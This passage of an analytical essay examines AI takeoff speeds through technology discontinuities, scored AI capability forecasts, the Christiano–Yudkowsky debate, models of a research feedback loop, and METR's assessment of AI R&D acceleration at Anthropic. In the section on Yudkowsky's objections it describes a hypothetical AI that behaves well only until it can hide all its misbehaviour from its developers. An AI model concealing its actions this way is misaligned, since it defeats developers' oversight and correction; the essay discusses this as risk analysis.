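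None of this reached the study's ten-year cut-off. That cut-off is sensible for comparing technologies as different as pyramids and superconductors, but too high for testing whether society had time to respond. A nine-year jump would not have counted, even though it would have been longer than all but one of the delays before governments' internet laws took effect. The surge in internet traffic in 1995 and 1996, about four and a half years ahead of its trend, would not have counted either. AI Impacts' results therefore show that enormous jumps are uncommon, but they are much weaker evidence about how often jumps of two or five years occur. Jumps of that size could still cause serious trouble in a field like AI, where researchers measure doubling times in months.

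### How the choice of curve decides the verdict

When the Great Eastern launched in 1858, it was about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) put the ship 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. AI Impacts had no long record of all ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the largest ships of the Royal Navy.

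But the navy's ships had grown faster than exponentially, in a way that fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. One divided by the cube of a ship's capacity falls in a nearly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. Against this curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early in capacity and 13 in weight.

Those small numbers are partly an artefact of the curve, which implies ships of unlimited size by 1869, so nothing launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it. The curve also soon failed, and no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* therefore gives a third answer of about 40 years. The ship lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the successful transatlantic cable of 1866.

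Even a good fit to a hyperbola would do little to show that change was gradual enough to manage. On this curve, a ship's capacity doubles each time the number of years left until 1869 falls to an eighth of what it was. A doubling that began in 1789 would take 70 years, the next would take under nine, and the one after that about 13 months. The navy's largest ships roughly followed this schedule for a while, growing from 2,351 tons in 1795 to 4,116 in 1859 and 8,946 in 1867. The continuity premise would hold throughout, because each ship arrived roughly when the curve predicted, but a dockyard that needed ten years to build a bigger dry dock could not have finished it in time for the doubling that began in 1859.

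### Steps in electronic components

In a newer study, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) find abrupt progress almost everywhere, though they define it very differently. They analysed 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues, picked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the level reached by the top 1% of each year's new products. They counted an advance whenever the record rose by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next, and treated advances in consecutive years as a single episode.

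Of the 63 episodes in the study, 49 (78%) lasted one observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

AI Impacts measured how far a new record was ahead of its past trend, whereas M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how long each burst of improvement lasted. If a chip's speed doubled once every five years and stayed flat in between, M'Hamdi and Jeong would record a one-year episode each time. AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, because five years' worth of progress had arrived after five years. If a component that had improved by 1% a decade suddenly gained 20%, it would be more than a century ahead of its trend, but M'Hamdi and Jeong would not count the gain as an advance because it is below their 26% threshold.

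So the 78% does not contradict AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. It may also overstate how uneven progress was. A record can only rise or stay flat, so even fairly steady improvement looks like a series of steps, and gaps in the data can make several years' gains appear in a single year. A manufacturer that improves a chip a little every month may also release a new version only once every few years. M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the 29 capabilities by hand, and they acknowledge that they did not test their results against a model of smooth progress.

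Steps can still matter to anyone who has to respond, though, even when the long-run trend is smooth. A safety agency that expects a three-year gain to arrive evenly will be badly behind if most of it comes in the first year. It was also hard to predict when the steps would come. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities, first from each capability's own history and then with twenty extra indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years tested.

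## Forecasts of AI capabilities, scored

The first AI researchers expected far too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline, and Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work also failed. Others were more cautious, and they were right. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled his colleagues in the early 1970s, most thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress.

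### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two covered recognising actions in videos and classifying images subtly altered to fool the AI. About 65 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, for prizes of $5,000 per test.

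| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Scores on MATH and MMLU were above the ranges that the forecasters had been 90% sure of. In 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% by June 2025. AI nearly reached that score three years early. AI did slightly worse than expected only on the altered images, which test robustness.

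The MATH result came out on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The forecast for June 2023 was 21%, so the delay would only have postponed the error. Measuring a forecast's error in years is less sensitive to such accidents of timing than measuring it on a single day.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each forecast. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's MATH forecasts were surprisingly high.

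Some people learned quickly from the mistake. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and both results in June 2023 fell near the middle of his expected range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts in another tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions, mostly about world events). Hypermind's forecasters came last, having again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. They had also predicted a best score of 52% on MATH for June 2025, but it had reached 94.8%, nearly twice that, by January 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

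### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers cover much more distant events. For each survey, the table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of matching or outperforming people at all or nearly all tasks. The wording differed somewhat between surveys.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
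| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and the 2019 figure from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The others come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. None of these dates has arrived, so none of the forecasts can be scored yet. But the forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so a planner who relied on the 2022 survey lost 13 years of expected preparation time.

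The dates also depend heavily on how the surveyors asked. In 2023, the combined answer was 17 years away for the half of respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 years away for the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. The survey's date for automating every occupation was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier, but still about 70 years later than its date for automating every task. The two sound like almost the same event, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the answers into one date takes judgement calls, because the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

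Forecasts of particular tasks are easier to score. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve such a problem even later, in about 2054.

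According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. If the solution holds, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late and the 2024 forecast about 28. The true errors would be slightly larger, because the surveys asked when a leading laboratory would be able to do a task within a year if it tried.

The forecast about top journals is harder to score, because human editors and referees decide what a journal publishes. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this forecast had failed, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

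Researchers also overestimated some progress. In the 2016 survey, they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. Experts also disagreed about mathematics. On a panel in 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A planner who looked only at the median forecast would have missed how many experts already thought it likely.

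### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because the organisers chose the questions and participants before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

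Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened. (QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
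| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event happening after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but here all four events happened. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were closely related, since better language models improved all four. Even with the strongest possible correlation, the chance of all four happening would have been at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'. The tournament is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate mistakes.

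The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30. Their error about AI therefore did not come from a general habit of expecting slow progress.

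Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results do not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

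### Gold at the Olympiad

A closely watched forecast about AI and mathematics came from a dispute over how suddenly AI would advance. Paul Christiano expects a fairly smooth acceleration, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt one. In late 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked soon, and settled on how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

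*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, with no money staked. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under contest time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, chosen by a rule based mostly on its position in the exam. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the end of 2025, and Christiano later asked for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to use the earlier deadline of the 2025 contest.

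In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano had given an AI gold an 8% chance, and he confirmed that it had happened. He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen. Neither model solved it in 2025. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked problem 3 that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. No AI solved problem 3.

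Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought gold unlikely. If their numbers are taken literally, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano initially recommended this update but later withdrew the recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

The result is weaker evidence about their wider dispute. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also expected to learn little from it about whether progress is continuous in fields that attract heavy investment, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate.

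The 2025 gold medal looked very unlikely in 2022, but it was a modest step by the time it happened. Google's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, though they took up to three days on some problems. In May 2025 a Google model solved a problem from the American olympiad that was harder than any of the five IMO problems solved in July. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that the medal mostly showed better reliability. All five solved problems were rated easy to medium, and even the hardest needed only a straightforward approach. The unsolved problem was among the three hardest since 2000.

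### Forecasters of fast change

Several forecasts of fast change have already failed. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the industry as a whole in September 2025, though some companies wrote very little code by hand by the following spring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled forecasts as misses, including these two. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be wrong more often than other forecasts.

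In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They called 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median was somewhat later. They also gave many dated figures for the period before it, so there is much more to score.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the scenario, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of its pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which put AI roughly four months behind the scenario 15 months after its publication.

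Progress on individual measures differed widely from the average. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The time horizon for coding grew at 66% of the pace of the curve first published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace of the corrected curve.

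The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gave 75% to 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to them, but they were still scoring their own predictions.

The scenario's main forecast remains unresolved. Simply stretching the timetable to 65% of the scenario's pace moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and a 75% pace puts it between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November the group estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, an outcome its own model had given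 a less than 4% chance (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Todd compared the forecasters in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026. The first two are Todd's own, from a panel he joined in August 2025, and were higher than most.

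| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

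Todd had not expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. The forecast of time horizons went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, but AI had reached three hours before many of them answered. Even the revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

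Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. He worked out this rule after the outcomes were known, so it has not yet been tested on new predictions. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Their underestimates were mainly of AI capability and revenue.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to a survey about 2025 came close on most AI tests. They predicted that AI would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and it scored 81%. But they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Respondents who expected human-level AI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it late.

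### Work inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, thinks these comparisons use the wrong evidence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons based on tests with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the test-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

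The test-based estimate of the time horizon for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He argues that tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

This is a serious objection to treating test results as a measure of what AI can do at work. The exact ratios are much less certain. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a direct measurement, and it lies beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Naam also discusses the reply that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. That could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because even a perfect AI would fall short if a quarter of the tasks were impossible as set. Anthropic, whose models may be well ahead, has not published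 comparable figures.

If the gap is 33-fold, horizons on real work are about five doublings behind the test-based level. They would reach today's test-based level in about 20 months if they doubled every 4 months, and in nearly three years if they doubled every 7 months. A constant gap therefore gives society more time but doesn't slow the growth that follows. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If this slower growth continues beyond those four months and also appears at other companies, it would support the gradualist argument much more than the size of the gap does.

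The forecasters he criticises share some of his doubts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". One was that nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### Why an underestimate is not a jump

A forecasting error is a gap between what happened and what somebody expected, whereas a discontinuity is a departure from the past trend. A forecaster who assumes the time horizon doubles every 7 months, when it really doubles every 4, will be badly wrong within two years even though progress never jumped.

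Much of the recent error came from missing a change in the rate of progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate lasted.

Test scores can also make steady progress look sudden. On an S-shaped curve like the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that gains the same amount of ability each year might score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and then 73%. Someone who sees only the first three scores and assumes the latest gain of 7 points will repeat each year would predict 26% for the fifth score instead of 50%.

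The 2022 MATH result is the best candidate for a real jump, since a single new system raised the record from 7% to 50%, three years ahead of the Hypermind forecast. But the test was little more than a year old, which was too short a trend to tell how many years of earlier progress the jump represented.

Most of these errors are therefore compatible with the continuity premise, but the claim that society has time to manage also requires that people know roughly how much time they have. If a university needed five years to change how it trains mathematicians, and in 2023 it accepted the researchers' date of 2045 for AI that proves publishable theorems, it would have planned to start in 2040.

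Planning for an early date instead of the median forecast would help. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2047, but a 10% chance by 2027. Such planning works only if forecasters give early dates enough weight, and superforecasters gave AI just a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold.

Slow adoption could still give people time to adjust after a capability arrives, as it has in most workplaces, but mathematicians have had little time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, and two days later Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting responses. Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own papers in the solutions to two very different problems. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction" and wrote that mathematical research would now have to change massively.

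## The argument for continuous AI takeoff and the feedback objection

Mathematicians had little time to adjust in 2026 because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. AI research is also largely mathematics and programming, so an AI that can do this work helps build the next AI. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether this feedback would make progress too sudden to manage.

The dispute began on the blog Overcoming Bias, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly). Yudkowsky argued that an AI better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would do the same, and that the whole process might take weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many firms that buy from and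 copy one another, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

Hanson expected change to be fast. In an article that same year, he suggested that the world economy might double every week to every month after the next great economic transition. He also expected the first humanlike machine minds to be copies of human brains, which looks unlikely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, though Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

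### Christiano's definition and argument

Christiano proposed a way to settle the question in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would require the world economy to grow faster than China's did in 2007, when it grew by 14%.

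Other writers use "slow" for longer takeoffs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, applies it to a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries and calls one that lasts months or years "moderate". But Christiano's definition fits the economic record. AI Impacts found that whenever world output doubled in some number of years, it had almost always doubled earlier over a period four times as long. The only exceptions came before 3000 BC, and output estimates for that period are very rough.

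An example discussed in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how little warning the definition guarantees. The example assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that AI output triples every year. In the table, AI starts by producing 1 unit for every 81 that people produce, and human output stays constant.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
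|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 | |
| 1 | 81 | 3 | 84 | 2% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90 | 7% |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 108 | 20% |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| 5 | 81 | 243 | 324 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and even 1% annual growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in one year, so this is a slow takeoff. If a government noticed the change in year 2, when AI produced a tenth of all output, and its new rules took effect two years later, AI would by then be producing half.

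Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of any powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it first. If the worse version is nearly as useful, people will use it, and it will change the world nearly as much. Weaker AI should therefore make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before stronger AI makes it grow by 100%, and Christiano thought the gap would probably be years. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expected weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" before anyone built the most powerful kind.

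Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to gradual progress, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument against continuous takeoff. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. He argued that a trait can change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve it, but AI developers work hard to make their systems useful and will find the small improvements along the way. AI Impacts' results give this some support, since jumps were more common in single features of a product than in measures that closely track its value.

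### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a design can contain 95% of a later design's technology and have almost none of its effect. No earlier company, for example, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The comparison with chimpanzees worried him for the same reason. Evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes, so a small change to a design can evidently unlock many abilities at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

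He also argued that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. Suppose an AI wants something its developers would not allow. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, they would probably catch it misbehaving, so it behaves well. A slightly better model that can hide everything no longer has that reason to behave. After seeing several well-behaved models in a row, the developers would wrongly expect the next one to behave well too, so the transfer premise would fail.

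His third objection was that weaker AI might never have much effect on economic output, because laws, habits and paperwork would hold it back. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came afterwards, so an AI that could design one in an hour would hardly help. So he expected ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI powerful enough to ignore these obstacles took over.

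Since 2021, companies have built worse versions of AI first, as Christiano expected, and more than a billion people use them. But the world economy is still growing at about its usual rate, even though AI can now solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, which favours Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's third objection also shows that two reassuring arguments conflict. If firms adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, workers get more time, but the economy is less likely to double over four years before much stronger AI arrives, and that doubling is the warning Christiano expected.

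### When the research feedback loop sustains itself

In the research feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes the loop in stages. Early AI helps programmers a little, later AI speeds up research more, and near-human AI could eventually do most of the work. The early stages take slightly less time than they would have under the old trend, and the last ones take much less.

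But ideas also get harder to find. Researchers can discover only once that removing duplicate pages from the training text helps, and the next improvement usually takes more work. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on which effect is stronger. The usual measure is the return to research, which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If it is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra work the next one needs, while below 1, progress slows unless companies add people or chips.

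The table shows a simple case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 months | 11 months | 10.5 months |
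| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

A self-sustaining loop can still be fairly slow. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about eight years with a return of 1.07 and just over three years with a return of 2. If huge numbers of AI researchers working around the clock cut the first doubling to a month, ten doublings would take about eight months with the lower return and just over three months with the higher one.

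In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues that one return is not enough. He models a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or human researchers, and finds that it requires two conditions.

1. AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, must rise fast enough. Otherwise the tasks only people can do hold everything up. If AI wrote code instantly but people still had to choose every experiment, the laboratory could go no faster than they chose.
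2. AI's efficiency, the amount of research it does per chip on those tasks, must also rise fast enough. Otherwise a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. He estimated that efficiency had been rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, the ratio of the two rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Doubling the research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required.

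Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizons. He assumed that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributed 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, and calculated a capability return of 3.45.

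Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, and he warns that it is not the probability of one. He chose the range of inputs to cover the published estimates, which disagree widely. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

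The model also leaves out the chips that companies use to train new models and test ideas. If each promising idea takes a month to test on 10,000 chips, adding a million AI researchers would mainly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. That could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. But companies are buying more chips every year, so progress could accelerate for some time even if the loop could not sustain itself.

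### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Sarma and colleagues regard AI's effect on AI research as the most useful early sign of rapid gains, but outsiders usually cannot see it. METR got a closer look in 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

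METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

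The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the all-developer figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would have raised the speed of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the same share applied to the 1.4 estimate, the figure would be only about 1.3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

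Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors go faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the best evidence on whether the loop, also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), can sustain itself.

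Unreleased models also affected how the trend looked. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its old pace. With the internal models included, the data look more like a lasting increase in speed. Outsiders could therefore mistake this increase for a one-time jump and, if the faster pace continues, underestimate how much will change over the next few years.

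Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

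METR's assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. It doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself. If AI tools made researchers twice as productive and then improved no further, progress would double in speed once and then stay at that speed.

### How forecasters responded

Many people had expected a smaller effect. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His forecast was well below the main estimate but close to what the lower estimate would imply.

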